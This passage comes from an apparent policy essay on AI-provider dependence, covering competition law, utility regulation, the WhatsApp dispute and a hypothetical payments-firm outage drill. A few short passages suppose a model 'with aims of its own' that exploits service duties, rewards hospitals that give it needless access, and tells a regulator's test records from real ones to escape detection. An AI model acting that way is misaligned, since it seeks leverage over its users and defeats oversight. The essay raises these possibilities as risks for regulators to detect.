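| What the claimant must show | AI chips | Cloud computing |
|---|---|---|
| A monopolist controls it | Likely | Doubtful, because three companies share most of the market |
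| Competitors cannot duplicate it | Likely for most AI companies, though Google and Amazon design chips of their own | Likely for most, though they can choose between hosts |
| The owner refuses competitors | Hard to show, because AI companies are mostly Nvidia's customers and not its competitors | Possible, because cloud hosts also sell AI models |
| Access is feasible | Only if there are chips to spare | Yes, if there is spare capacity |

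Nvidia comes closest to being a monopolist, but scarcity would make a lawsuit over its chips difficult. According to *Essential Facilities*, the doctrine is most likely to be useful where many competitors share a facility with excess capacity. During a chip shortage, a court that ordered Nvidia to supply one AI company would be taking chips from another. Chips also give their maker less continuing power than a service does, because Nvidia cannot easily switch off a chip that a customer has bought and installed.

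Cloud computing is more like the St. Louis terminals, because some of its owners compete with the companies that have to use it. Caffarra worries that a model's owner has the same conflict of interest and may offer worse terms to companies whose applications compete with its own. A cloud host looks unlikely to refuse a competing AI company outright, partly because Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. It might more plausibly give the competitor's model slower service or less capacity. In Europe, the Android Auto exception would help an AI company that complained, because cloud platforms exist for other companies to use. The company would still have to show that one host was dominant.

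### Chatbots on WhatsApp

In the most important recent dispute over access for AI companies, the facility is WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that businesses use to reach WhatsApp users. People had been able to chat there with ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller services such as Luzia and Poke (The Brussels Times, *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored*, 2026). The ban took effect on 15 January 2026 and left only Meta's own assistant. In March Meta let the others back in for a fee, which Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026).

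On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp while it investigated, according to *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order can last until June 2029. Meta said it would appeal, and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a product that many European businesses pay for. Its complaint about the price has some merit, since the Android Auto ruling allows a platform's owner to charge an appropriate fee. The Commission replied that it was only restoring the terms Meta had offered before the ban.

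ChatGPT has its own app and website, so OpenAI could hardly show that it cannot do business without WhatsApp. Lawyers disagree about whether it will have to show this. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* (2026) expects the final decision to depend on whether access is indispensable or merely attractive. But the legal blogger escadas, in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, argues that the Android Auto ruling already covers the case, because Meta clearly built the interface for other companies. The Commission seems to be preparing that argument, because it describes the interface as infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". It also rejected Meta's claim that rivals did not need WhatsApp, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

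This was fast for a competition case, but almost five months still passed between the start of the ban and the order. The Commission had issued only one such order before under its current rules. The new order may not last. When the Commission imposed similar measures on the data company IMS Health in 2001, a court suspended them within a few months, according to Steptoe.

Lawmakers can save time by writing access duties into law in advance, as the EU's Digital Markets Act does for the largest platforms. In July 2026 the Commission used the act to impose binding measures on Google about AI assistants and Android, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. None of the act's duties fitted WhatsApp's business interface, as Steptoe explains, so the Commission had to rely on ordinary competition law there.

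### More companies selling the same model

If the start-up won its access back, the hospitals would have two triage products to choose from, and neither seller could raise its price much without losing hospitals to the other. But the provider would still run the model behind both. Unless the court also controlled the wholesale price, the provider could charge the start-up more, and the start-up would pass the increase on to the hospitals. The provider could also serve the start-up badly, for example by answering its requests slowly or with an older version of the model. Verizon's competitors had a legal right to access, but their orders still went unfilled, and regulators needed daily and weekly reports to check that Verizon had fixed the problem.

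Giving rivals access to a model can also make more people dependent on it. Suppose 100 emergency rooms use AI for triage, 60 with one company's model and 40 with a second company's. A regulator then orders the larger company to rent its model to competitors cheaply. The second company finds that renting costs less than training, so it retires its own model. Three start-ups enter the market, renting the larger company's model on the same terms. Five companies now sell triage, and the price has fallen. But a fault in the one remaining model would stop triage at all 100 emergency rooms instead of 60, with no second model to switch to.

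This could happen because, as Scalia worried, competitors who can share a facility have less reason to invest in their own. The regulator could set the access fee high enough that training a separate model still made financial sense, or let the right of access expire after a few years. Either would keep more models in the market, but a high fee would also shut out some of the start-ups the order was supposed to help.

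If the model had aims beyond its task, an access order could strengthen its position. More hospitals would use it, under more brand names, and a hospital that switched suppliers because it distrusted the results might get the same model.

The effect depends on what the regulator opens. If AI companies can get chips and computing on fair terms, more of them can train their own models. Opening WhatsApp to AI assistants lets those built on different models reach its users. Both measures make any one model easier to replace, so a regulator worried about dependence should try them before ordering a company to share its model.

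None of these measures would make it easier to stop using AI. If competition makes triage software cheaper, more hospitals will probably buy it and lay off their nurses, and a competition authority would have good reason to count the lower price as a success. A hospital that wanted its nurses back could not use the essential facilities doctrine, because the hospital is not trying to compete with anyone.

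## Should AI providers be regulated as public utilities?

Public utility law protects ordinary customers as well as competitors. A *public utility* is a business, such as a water or power company, that must by law serve everyone on fair terms because the public depends on it. If the ten hospitals' provider were a utility, it could not triple its price at will or threaten to cut them off.

### Grain warehouses in Chicago

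American courts accepted this kind of control in a dispute over grain storage. In the early 1870s, the owners of Chicago's grain warehouses agreed on rates among themselves and published them every January. Illinois set a maximum of two cents a bushel for the first 30 days, required the owners to get licences, and forbade them to charge some customers more than others. A court fined one firm, Munn & Scott, $100 for charging more than the maximum and operating without a licence.

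In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a firm argued that Illinois was taking its property without due process. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Chief Justice Morrison Waite quoted Lord Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, who had written that property "affected with a public interest" was no longer purely private. Hale thought a ferry operator, for example, had to run the boat at the proper times, keep it in good order and charge a reasonable toll.

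Waite thought a business could be regulated if it affected the community at large. A year later, according to *Affected With a Public Interest*, Justice Joseph Bradley tied the principle to monopoly. The difference matters for AI because hospitals may badly need a kind of model that several companies can supply, and those companies might meet Waite's test without meeting Bradley's.

Legislators and judges developed these ideas into four main duties:

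- *Serve all comers*, as far as capacity allows. American gas law, for instance, does not let regulators force a company to take on a new customer if that would harm its service to existing ones, according to the text on govinfo.
- *Charge just and reasonable rates*, which cover the company's costs and a fair return on its investment.
- *Do not discriminate* between customers in similar positions.
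- *Do not abandon the service* without permission.

The last duty, to keep operating, came later. Waite wrote that an owner could escape public control by giving up the business, so owners could still have threatened customers with closure.

### Why a gas company cannot simply leave

The Natural Gas Act of 1938 removed that threat for gas sold across state lines. Under section 7(b), a company may not abandon a service until a federal commission has held a hearing and approved the abandonment. To approve it, the commission must find either that the gas supply has run too low to justify continuing the service or that the public convenience or necessity permits the company to stop.

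In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Sunray Mid-Continent Oil Co. v. Federal Power Commission* (1960), a gas producer with a 20-year contract wanted a permit that would expire when the contract did. The commission would offer only a permit with no end date, and the court sided with the commission. If a pipeline company could leave whenever a contract ended, the court reasoned, a local economy that had come to depend on gas "would be at its mercy". The company could also escape price control by writing contracts that ended if the commission cut its prices.

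In the earlier bargaining example, the hospital that had lost its staff and had no rival provider stood to lose 70 a year by refusing a demand, so it conceded 35. Under such a rule, the provider would need a regulator's permission to stop the service or raise the price. If the hospital refused the demand, the service would continue on the old terms. The hospital would lose nothing by refusing, so it would have no reason to concede anything, although it would still lose 70 a year if the model disappeared.

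Regulating AI providers as utilities works only if the duties are imposed together. A provider that had to keep serving customers but could charge any price would set a price nobody could pay. The regulator also has to monitor quality, because if the provider could make triage worse by an amount worth 10 a year to the hospital without getting caught, the hospital might still pay 5 to prevent it.

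Gas law can also bind customers. In 1966 the Supreme Court upheld a finding that a company had broken section 7(b) by abandoning facilities to avoid paying higher gas prices. In *Panhandle Eastern Pipe Line Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, an appeals court had to consider whether a company's decision to stop buying gas counted as abandonment. A law for AI should bind only the provider, because otherwise hospitals might need permission to stop using the provider's system.

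### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Sam Altman has said he sees a future in which "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) describes utilities, from railways to slaughterhouses, as businesses that usually provide a service other activities need and face limited competition. Sitaraman, Morgan Ricks and two other law professors have tried to revive utility law, which American law schools had largely stopped teaching as a single subject. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Networks, Platforms, and Utilities*, Ricks, Sitaraman and colleagues complain that lawyers study banks, power grids and phone networks separately even though they raise similar problems. The second edition of their textbook includes cloud computing.

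One thing that can limit competition is cost. A market is a *natural monopoly* if one company can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more companies could by dividing it between them:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Suppose training a triage model costs $1 billion and serving each hospital costs $1 million. One company can serve 1,000 hospitals for $2 billion. Two companies that each train a model and serve 500 hospitals spend $3 billion in total. If they compete hard, the price falls towards $1 million per hospital, and neither recovers its training costs. Eventually one leaves the market, and the other can raise its price because it no longer has a competitor.

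Tejas Narechania's *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) argues that some AI applications are natural monopolies, particularly those that cost a lot to develop and that improve as more people use them. In those cases, Narechania thinks public oversight usually works better than competition.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that competitors can catch up with the leading AI companies cheaply. About four companies compete to build the best general-purpose models, and others match each advance roughly six months later at a fraction of the cost. Each gain in ability requires much more computing, so a slightly weaker model costs much less to train, and better methods keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of ability. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a large user base protects the leader, because companies now improve models mainly by having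 them practise on problems with checkable answers, which requires little user data.

If the second company in the example could train its model for $50 million, the two together would spend $2.05 billion instead of $3 billion. The market would still meet the strict definition of a natural monopoly, but competition would waste very little money.

This is a good answer for customers who are choosing a model for the first time, but the hospitals chose theirs years ago. Sitaraman also counts the *functional monopoly* as a limit on competition, where a company has some users to itself because they would find it too expensive to switch. Four rival providers and a dozen cheap imitators do not help a hospital that needs a year and a new safety approval to move to any of them. The difficulty of switching is therefore a better reason for utility duties than the cost of training, but it justifies them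 only for customers who cannot readily leave.

### Slow regulators and protected companies

Setting a fair price for a model would be difficult because models change so quickly. In the Sunray case, the commission's lawyer confirmed that the commission had not reached a final decision in any contested price case against a major gas producer in six years. A provider might retire several generations of a model in that time.

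Narechania and Sitaraman answer the complaint that AI moves too fast to regulate by noting that the industry's structure changes much more slowly than its products. That answer works well for rules about who may own a cloud business, but less well for price rules. Gas law offers a simpler way to handle prices. A company that wanted to raise an existing customer's price had to give 30 days' notice, and the commission could hold a hearing and suspend the increase. With the same power, an AI regulator could freeze a tripled price while it investigated, without first working out what triage should cost.

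Goldstein and Salib object more fundamentally to utility regulation, which they say usually lets one company dominate a market while the government controls its prices and quality. They think this would be a disaster for AI because not even the leading researchers can predict which approach will work, so many companies need to place expensive bets. Even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, they would advise governments to do nothing for now.

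Regulators may also come to protect the companies they supervise. The Vindicator's *Should our federal government regulate artificial intelligence?* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years. The Natural Gas Act has the same weakness, since a company needs a certificate to start selling gas as well as permission to stop. An AI law could require companies to get permission before ending a service but not before starting one.

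Even then, some start-ups might refuse to take hospitals as customers if they could never drop them. Sunray wanted a permit with an end date for much the same reason. A regulator could limit the problem by applying the duty only to designated essential uses and by letting a small provider leave once another company had taken over its customers.

Congress would have to pass a new law to regulate AI providers as public utilities. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) warns against stretching old laws to fit AI and calls for a new expert agency. It is also sceptical of letting the AI industry regulate itself through its own body, an idea that Altman and Elon Musk have praised. The American body this would copy, which oversees stockbrokers, works only because a government agency supervises it and it enforces laws that Congress passed. An industry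 body would be a particularly poor judge of whether one of its own members had good reason to stop serving a hospital.

### Fair treatment from a system that says no

An AI provider has to refuse some requests, such as help with making a biological weapon, whereas a power company does not ask how its customers use electricity. The provider may also reasonably answer a hospital laboratory's question about a virus but refuse the same question from a stranger. Laws against discrimination can allow this because they require equal treatment only for customers in similar positions, though somebody has to decide which positions are similar.

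The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much could depend on the wording of a utility law. Anthropic had ruled out two military uses of Claude. If the law had required it to fulfil every lawful request, the Pentagon would have had the right to demand both uses, and leverage would have shifted from the company to the government.

A workable rule could let providers refuse certain kinds of requests but not particular customers. They would have to publish their restrictions in advance, apply them equally and give notice before adding new ones. Enforcing this rule would take effort. Narechania and Sitaraman concede that regulators find unequal treatment hard to detect, and that customers may be afraid to report a company they depend on. Unequal treatment is even harder to detect with AI, because a model can give different answers to the same question even when the provider treats everyone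 fairly.

### Keeping an unsafe model running

A duty of continuous service protects the hospitals from being cut off by their provider, but it could also stop the provider from withdrawing a dangerous model. AI tools that help radiologists read chest X-rays are available in around half of England's NHS trusts, according to Internet Policy Review. If engineers found that one of these tools was missing a type of tumour, they would have to wait for a hearing before switching it off under a rule like section 7(b). The prospect of a hearing might also discourage providers from looking for faults.

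The simplest remedy is a safety exception. The provider could suspend the model immediately, send its evidence to the regulator within hours, and restore the service if the regulator disagreed. But this would give providers a pretext for cutting off service. In *United Gas Pipe Line Co. v. McCombs* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court explained why gas law allowed no exceptions. A Texas well had stopped producing in 1966, and the leaseholder stopped supplying gas without asking permission. A few years later, new leaseholders found more gas deeper underground and arranged to sell it to a chemical company. The court ruled that they still owed it to the original pipeline company. It reasoned that if producers could decide for themselves that the gas had run out, they would control in practice whether the service continued.

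A provider in a price dispute might likewise claim to have found a serious fault in its model as a pretext for suspending the customer's service. This would be less tempting if the provider had to suspend the model for every customer using it in the same way, and restore it on the same terms. It would then lose income from all of them and gain nothing in the dispute.

Even an honest provider and a quick regulator might decide to leave a faulty model running. Suppose a fault in the triage model harms three patients a day, and a replacement will take 60 days to approve. Leaving the model on would harm 180 patients. If emergency rooms without nurses would harm 20 patients a day, switching it off would harm 1,200. If hospitals had enough nurses in reserve to reduce that to one a day, switching it off would harm only 60. Whether it is safer to switch the model off therefore depends on the hospitals'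 fallback.

This calculation assumes the fault stays the same. If the model had aims of its own, the harm could grow the longer it ran, and a regulator that compared only the first 60 days could leave it on too long.

### A duty to provide triage, by whatever means

Another answer is to require the provider to maintain a service rather than a particular model. The provider would have to ensure that patients in the ten hospitals could always get competent triage, but it could use an older model, a rival's model or nurses on standby. It could then switch off a faulty model without breaking the law, and it would have a financial reason to keep a replacement ready.

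Gas law already works somewhat like this. In the Texas case, the duty covered all the gas at any depth under the land, not only the gas from the failed well. The court noted that if the leaseholder had asked permission to stop, the commission might have found that drilling deeper could restore the service.

The duty to prepare a fallback should apply only when a provider knowingly takes on essential work, because the seller of a general-purpose model may not know which customers use it to triage patients. Providers would charge more for accepting this duty, so hospitals would see the cost of their dependence before they dismissed nurses. The duty would still need a safety exception for the hours before the replacement took over. But it deals with the conflict between keeping a service running and stopping it when it is unsafe better than an exception alone, because the provider has to prepare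 the fallback before anything goes wrong.

### A model the public owns

Governments could also supply AI themselves. Narechania and Sitaraman favour *public options*, public services that compete with private ones. A public option can restrain private prices and give customers an alternative. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a Japanese government plan for a supercomputer that AI companies could use, and warn that an American programme for researchers might spend its money renting computers from the dominant cloud companies. *After the AI Crash*, a 2026 white paper described in Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *governing artificial intelligence*, proposes turning data centres left stranded by a crash into a public cloud.

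Goldstein and Salib doubt that a government could compete at the frontier, where Meta has reportedly offered top engineers pay packages of $100 million. But a public model would not have to be the best to keep emergency rooms open. If companies can match the leaders cheaply six months later, as they argue, a health service could run a slightly older open-weight model on its own computers. Goldstein and Salib would support a state-run project with a specific aim that the market is unlikely to pursue, and a standby model that sits idle most of the year seems a good candidate.

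Other proposals would give the public a right to use the existing companies' products or a share of the companies themselves. Chen (2026) observes in *Access to Generative AI* that access to a technology tends to become a right once people cannot take part in society without it. Schneier and Sanders (2026) want politicians to ensure fair and universal access to AI, as they write in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed putting half the shares of the leading AI companies in a public wealth fund, according to *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026).

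Buying shares would do less for the hospitals than running a standby model, because the same companies would still supply them. The government would also profit from high prices, so capping them would lose it money. Weber's point about bureaucracies, that an indispensable service benefits whoever commands it, applies here. A government that owned the only triage model could use it as leverage over hospitals or regions that opposed its policies. It might also be slow to admit that its own model was unsafe. Sitaraman, in *Public Options*, acknowledges trade-offs in public AI, including the state's ability to run it and continued dependence on companies.

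### What utility duties leave alone

Utility duties mainly restrain providers and do much less to restrain governments. After the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, India asked Washington for assurances against abrupt cutoffs, according to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). India wanted to build models such as Claude into its digital infrastructure. No Indian utility law could have guaranteed access, because a provider cannot lawfully supply a model that its own government has blocked.

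Public utility duties would not reduce dependence on AI as a whole, and might increase it. Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which four companies have automated about 6% of the world economy but compete so hard that their profit margins are around 1%. A regulator could barely lower their prices, even though much of the world could not manage without them. A guarantee of cheap, continuous service would also make it seem safer for hospitals to let their remaining nurses go.

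Fines and the loss of a licence would not deter an AI system with aims of its own as they deter a company. A strict duty of continuous service might even help the system, because its provider would find it harder to remove. But the ban on discrimination could work against it. To enforce the ban, a regulator would need to send identical patient records through different hospitals' accounts and compare the answers. If triage were consistently better at hospitals that had given the system access it did not need, the regulator would have grounds to investigate, whether the provider or the system was responsible. The test would fail if the system could tell the regulator's records from real ones.

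## What signs would show that reliance is turning into leverage?

If a regulator finds that triage is better at hospitals that have given the model extra access, those hospitals may already be making concessions to get good service. Managers would want to know sooner, while they can still rehire nurses or find another supplier. They can check whether the alternatives to a system still work, how much essential work relies on the same model, and what people put up with to keep it. Weak alternatives and wide use are signs of dependence, but only what people put up with shows that someone is benefiting from that dependence.

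### What an adoption rate of 86% leaves out

Adoption is the easiest thing to count. In the latest Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey of AI in finance, published in October 2026, 86% of the 196 responding firms were using AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The figure was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators warned that changes in the survey's scope and respondents limit direct comparison.

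Like the share of Epic's customers that use its AI, this figure measures only reliance. Suppose 86 of 100 firms use AI this year, and all of them could manage for a week without it. Three years later, 40 of them have laid off the people who could take over the AI's work, but the adoption rate is still 86%.

Among the 105 firms that completed the survey's full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. So people still make the most sensitive decisions at nearly all these firms. This is more reassuring about control than about dependence, because someone who approves an agent's recommendations all day may lose the ability to reach the same conclusions without it.

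The firms also reported that 79% of their cloud and computing relationships were with three suppliers. And 81% of firms relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances about safety, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Neither figure shows how long a firm could keep working without a supplier. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) reports how often businesses use AI and how important they consider it, separately from whether they use it. That is an improvement, but managers are guessing at a tool's importance until they switch it off, so regulators would learn more by asking firms when they last worked a full day without it.

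### How long could the work go on?

British financial regulators already require firms to set an *impact tolerance*, the longest or most severe disruption they may allow, for each of their important services. The FCA's *Building operational resilience* puts the limit at the first point where disruption would cause intolerable harm to consumers or risk to market integrity. Firms must treat services separately, so viewing a mortgage account online and banking by telephone count as two services, according to National Law Review.

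An impact tolerance makes it possible to judge whether a system takes too long to replace:

Gap = time to replace the system − time the firm can stay within its tolerance without it

A firm depends on an AI system if replacing it would take longer than the firm can cope without it. If a billing model takes 60 days to replace but clerks can do the bills by hand for 90, losing it is not an emergency. Losing a triage model that takes only one day to replace is an emergency if the remaining nurses can cope for just six hours.

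A long replacement time can be a warning sign, measured from when a firm decides to stop using an AI system until the replacement does all the old work to the old standard. Swapping the model behind the Pentagon's software would have taken minutes, but removing Claude took more than seven months. The trade association techUK (2026) likewise measures concentration partly by how hard it is to switch under stress and how long a firm needs to regain control, not just by how many suppliers the firm has. A firm can time a real switch for a small part of its work, and a regulator can ask to see the records. A long replacement time may be a false alarm if most of it is paperwork that officials could speed up in an emergency.

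A firm also needs to know how much worse the replacement would be. Blair Hudson of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia describes a way to narrow the search. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, combines published results from 452 tests of AI models to rank 288 models in 38 areas of banking. Each test works like a series of matches in which the model with the higher score beats the other. Results on some tests count for more:

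Weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination is how far apart a test puts the best models, coverage is the share of recent models that have taken it, and recency is how new those models are. A test that scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 on these measures gets a weight of only 0.054. Hudson then rescales the ratings so that the average model scores 50 and ten points equal one standard deviation.

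Such scores can help a bank find work that only one provider's models do well. If its main model scores 68 for regulation and compliance, another company's model that scores 66 is a plausible substitute, but if the best alternative scores 52, the bank may have none. However, few models have taken the specialist tests that matter most for compliance, and the formula gives rarely used tests little weight, as Hudson acknowledges. The ranking can therefore produce a shortlist, but a large gap could be a false alarm if both models handle the bank's own cases equally well.

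The bank can find out by running a few hundred past cases with known answers through both models, and can then estimate the price of switching:

Cost of failover = cost of the move + extra errors × cost of each error

Suppose switching to a substitute costs a bank £150,000, and the substitute makes two more errors in every 1,000 documents. At 50,000 documents a month and £20 to correct each error, the bank would pay another £2,000 a month. The bank could tolerate that for years, but a hospital could not tolerate the same increase if each error were a missed heart attack.

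### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

An AI system can be accurate, fair and well documented and still be impossible to replace. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) argues that firms often check for those qualities but neglect replaceability, partly because different departments are responsible for them. Shelby sorts the AI systems a firm relies on by how critical they are and by what would happen without them. A system is *substitutable* if the firm could adopt another model with acceptable effort, *degradable* if it could fall back on people or simpler software within its impact tolerance, and *irreducible* if it could do neither, which makes a critical system effectively indispensable.

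The classification depends on whether the fallback works. Firms often cite human oversight as a safeguard, but Shelby counts it only if the firm has enough staff who can still do the work without AI and who practise often enough. Otherwise the fallback is "fictional", whatever the firm's records show. The date of the last full test is therefore one of the easiest warning signs to collect, since an auditor can ask for it in one email. An old date matters little if the work could wait a month, and a recent one can be falsely reassuring if the firm chose a quiet day and warned everyone in advance.

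To find out how many staff can still do the work, a manager should count those who have done it unaided in the past three months, then test some of them on a sample of real cases. Job titles are a poor guide, since a nurse who has only ever approved the model's triage decisions is still called a triage nurse. A falling headcount may be a false alarm if there is less work to do.

Shelby also warns of failures that a time limit would miss. A model that decides who gets credit may become less accurate as a bank takes on a new kind of customer, while still answering every application on time. If the impact tolerance counts only hours offline, the bank will record no failure. Shelby would also set a limit on wrong answers and regularly test the model on cases whose answers the firm already knows. The same tests could catch a provider that had quietly moved the firm to a weaker model. Shelby concedes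 that monitoring is harder when the model belongs to another company, which can change the version without notice.

Psychologists have adapted questionnaires about internet and smartphone overuse to measure individuals' reliance on chatbots. People rate how strongly they agree that, for example, they feel uneasy without a chatbot or cannot finish their work unaided. An employer or a university could repeat the questions every year to see whether scores rise.

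The total score can mislead because it mixes distress at losing the AI with inability to work without it. An employee who would miss a chatbot's company but work just as well without it may score higher than one who feels calm about losing it but can't write code without it. An employer should therefore report the two kinds of answer separately and add a short test without AI.

### One model behind several suppliers

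Managers can measure how far a firm's dependence has spread by listing its essential functions and counting those that would breach their impact tolerance without a given model. Counting every function that uses the model would exaggerate the dependence. If 12 of 20 essential functions use it but nine could go back to people or older software before breaching their tolerance, the firm depends on the model for three of the 20.

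The count is harder when a firm buys AI from several vendors. A bank might buy fraud checks from one company and customer service software from another without knowing that both run on the same model. Suppose each product fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both will fail on the same day about once in 27 years. If every failure comes from the shared model, both will fail together three or four days a year.

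The bank can ask each vendor which model, version and cloud host it uses, and can check which products stop together during real outages. If two vendors use different models from the same provider, the shared name may be a false alarm, though a dispute with that provider would still threaten both. Shelby gives the example of a firm that uses one provider's model for customer service, internal tools and checking new customers' documents. Losing all of these at once could be critical even if no single use is.

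No firm can see how many others share its supplier. Regulators need that information to score providers for systemic importance. In the European Union, they could get some of it from the registers that financial firms must keep. But firms still classify their services inconsistently, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud for financial services* (2025), so adding up the registers may miss some shared suppliers and count others twice. The problem is also growing, as the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warned that AI was deepening the links between financial firms through common technologies and providers.

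### What people put up with to keep a system

The first sign of leverage may be that a provider can withhold information from its customers. In 2021 Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that cloud companies' power to set terms could lead to secrecy, leaving customers without the information they need to monitor risks. "We have seen some of that going on," he told reporters, according to Data Center Dynamics.

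Customers who accept worse terms without complaint may be dependent on the provider, or they may be content. To tell the difference, a competition authority could compare customers who can leave with customers who cannot. Suppose a provider asks everyone for 20% more. Customers with a tested alternative bargain the increase down to 5%, while the rest pay the full 20%. The difference of 15 percentage points is a rough measure of leverage, if the customers are otherwise alike. If everyone pays the full increase, the provider's costs may have gone up.

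Exemptions are a better-documented sign of leverage. Government auditors could list every rule that an agency has waived for an AI system, with the reason and end date for each waiver. They should worry most about waivers that cite the lack of an alternative and that officials keep renewing. The Pentagon's continued use of Claude after the blacklisting would have been a misleading sign of lasting leverage, because the military was already moving to other models.

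Auditors could also compare how long organisations take to act on safety findings. If hospitals fix serious faults in replaceable systems within ten days but leave similar faults in their triage model for 90, they may be afraid of disrupting the model. The repair could also be more complicated, or the hospital may have decided in writing that the finding was mistaken. Hospitals may even be right to leave a faulty model on because they have too few nurses to work without it, but doing so is still strong evidence of dependence.

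One sign is a refusal to consider shutdown, which can appear in emergency plans, contracts and ministers' promises. A sound plan names who may switch the system off, in what circumstances, and what would take over. If the hospitals' plan covers power cuts and cyberattacks but no situation in which managers would turn off the model, they have in effect ruled out doing so. A promise to give notice before switching the model off is different because it still allows shutdown. The presidential memo on models that soldiers depend on also allowed it, since the memo restrained providers but left the military free to stop using their models.

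The party that benefits from a concession may be the one that holds the leverage. Higher prices and looser contract terms benefit the provider. If hospitals keep giving a model access that its provider never requested and does not profit from, investigators should test whether the model does better work where it has more access. If a government could replace any supplier within a week but would not consider even a brief pause in using AI, it depends on AI as a whole.

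### A payments firm's weekend without its main model

A hypothetical payments firm uses an AI model to detect fraud. At weekends the firm handles 10,000 payments an hour, and the model holds 100 of them for a person to review. The firm has kept its old fraud software, which follows fixed rules and holds 300 an hour. At 6 p.m. one Friday, the firm blocks its own access to the model for 48 hours.

It has set three limits in advance. Payments must restart within two hours, the standard The Stack reports for payments firms' continuity plans. No customer may wait more than 24 hours for a review, and no more than 60 fraudulent payments may get through.

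| What the firm measured | Result | Limit or normal level |
|---|---|---|
| Time until payments restarted | 3 hours | Limit of 2 hours |
| Payments awaiting review on Sunday at 6 p.m. | 3,600 | Normally almost none |
| Longest wait for a review | 15 hours | Limit of 24 hours |
| Fraudulent payments that got through | 52 | Limit of 60, normally 40 |
| Time to clear the backlog afterwards | 75 hours | No limit set |
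| Other functions that stopped | Checks on new customers' documents | None expected |

The late restart breached the firm's impact tolerance, but it is the least worrying result. The restart was late because a password for the old software had expired, which nobody would have discovered by reading the emergency plan. The firm can fix that in an afternoon and test again.

The backlog is more serious. The old software held 300 payments an hour for review, but the 30 reviewers on duty could handle only 240. They also had nothing to review for the first three hours. They began to catch up when the model came back on Sunday evening, but weekday traffic is twice as heavy and left them time for only 40 old cases an hour. They finished on Wednesday at 9 p.m., so two days without the model disrupted the firm for five days.

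The firm depends on the model, though managers could miss this because it stayed within its limits on waiting and fraud during a drill held on a quiet weekend. With the password fixed, the wait for a review would reach 24 hours after four days of weekend traffic, or after only 16 hours of weekday traffic. Engineers estimate that moving to another company's model would take 20 days, so the wait would reach 24 hours more than two weeks before the move was finished.

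The reviewers' speed is an early warning. The 20 who had learned the job before the model arrived each handled 9.5 payments an hour, while the ten newer ones, who were used to reading the model's summaries, each handled five. If the experienced reviewers left and their successors worked at the newcomers' speed, the firm could last only eight hours on a weekday instead of 16, even though neither the model nor the firm's adoption rate had changed.

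The document checks stopped because the software behind them, though bought from a different vendor, used the same model through the firm's own cloud account. If the vendor had used its own account, the checks would have continued and the firm would have missed the connection, so it still needs to ask its other vendors which models they use.

The old fraud software contains no AI, so the drill tested whether the firm could do this job without AI. Switching to another provider's model for the weekend would have tested only the firm's dependence on its current provider.

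The managers' next decisions might show whether the provider has leverage, which the table does not. With the old software, the firm could keep up by adding eight reviewers of average speed to each weekend shift and 45 to each weekday shift. If the managers hire some of these reviewers and invite a second supplier to bid, they weaken the provider's position. Suppose instead that they do nothing with the results, and that at the next renewal the provider asks to keep customers' payment data. If they agree because leaving would take 20 days, the provider has used the firm's dependence to win a concession.

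## What would keep an AI system replaceable?

The payments firm could respond to its drill by hiring more reviewers or by inviting a second supplier to bid. A second supplier would protect it from a price rise, but not if every model failed at once. Hiring reviewers would help in both cases but would cost far more. No practical remedy restrains the provider, the AI system and overall dependence on AI equally well, so most organisations will need several.

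Governments and businesses should also adopt remedies now, before it becomes too costly to reverse course, according to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI in American critical infrastructure. The paper argues that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, and that as it displaces workers, there will be fewer opportunities for people to step in. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and notes that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. It also argues that the AI boom is strong enough to pay for safeguards, but only for a limited time.

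Their argument about timing is stronger for skills than for software. Some software may become cheaper to replace as AI improves, but nurses become harder to bring back with every year they are away. If the ten hospitals cannot afford every remedy at once, they should protect their triage staff first.

### Agreeing how to leave before signing

The hospitals have the most bargaining power before they sign a contract, while six companies are still competing for it. They should use that power to agree on a staged plan for removing the model, covering how they would take work away from it, who would do that work, and how the provider would help. For example, the provider might promise a year of service at the old price after the hospitals gave notice, and keep the version they had tested available throughout. The Pentagon was still asking large contractors how much they relied on Claude days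 before it ordered them to stop using it.

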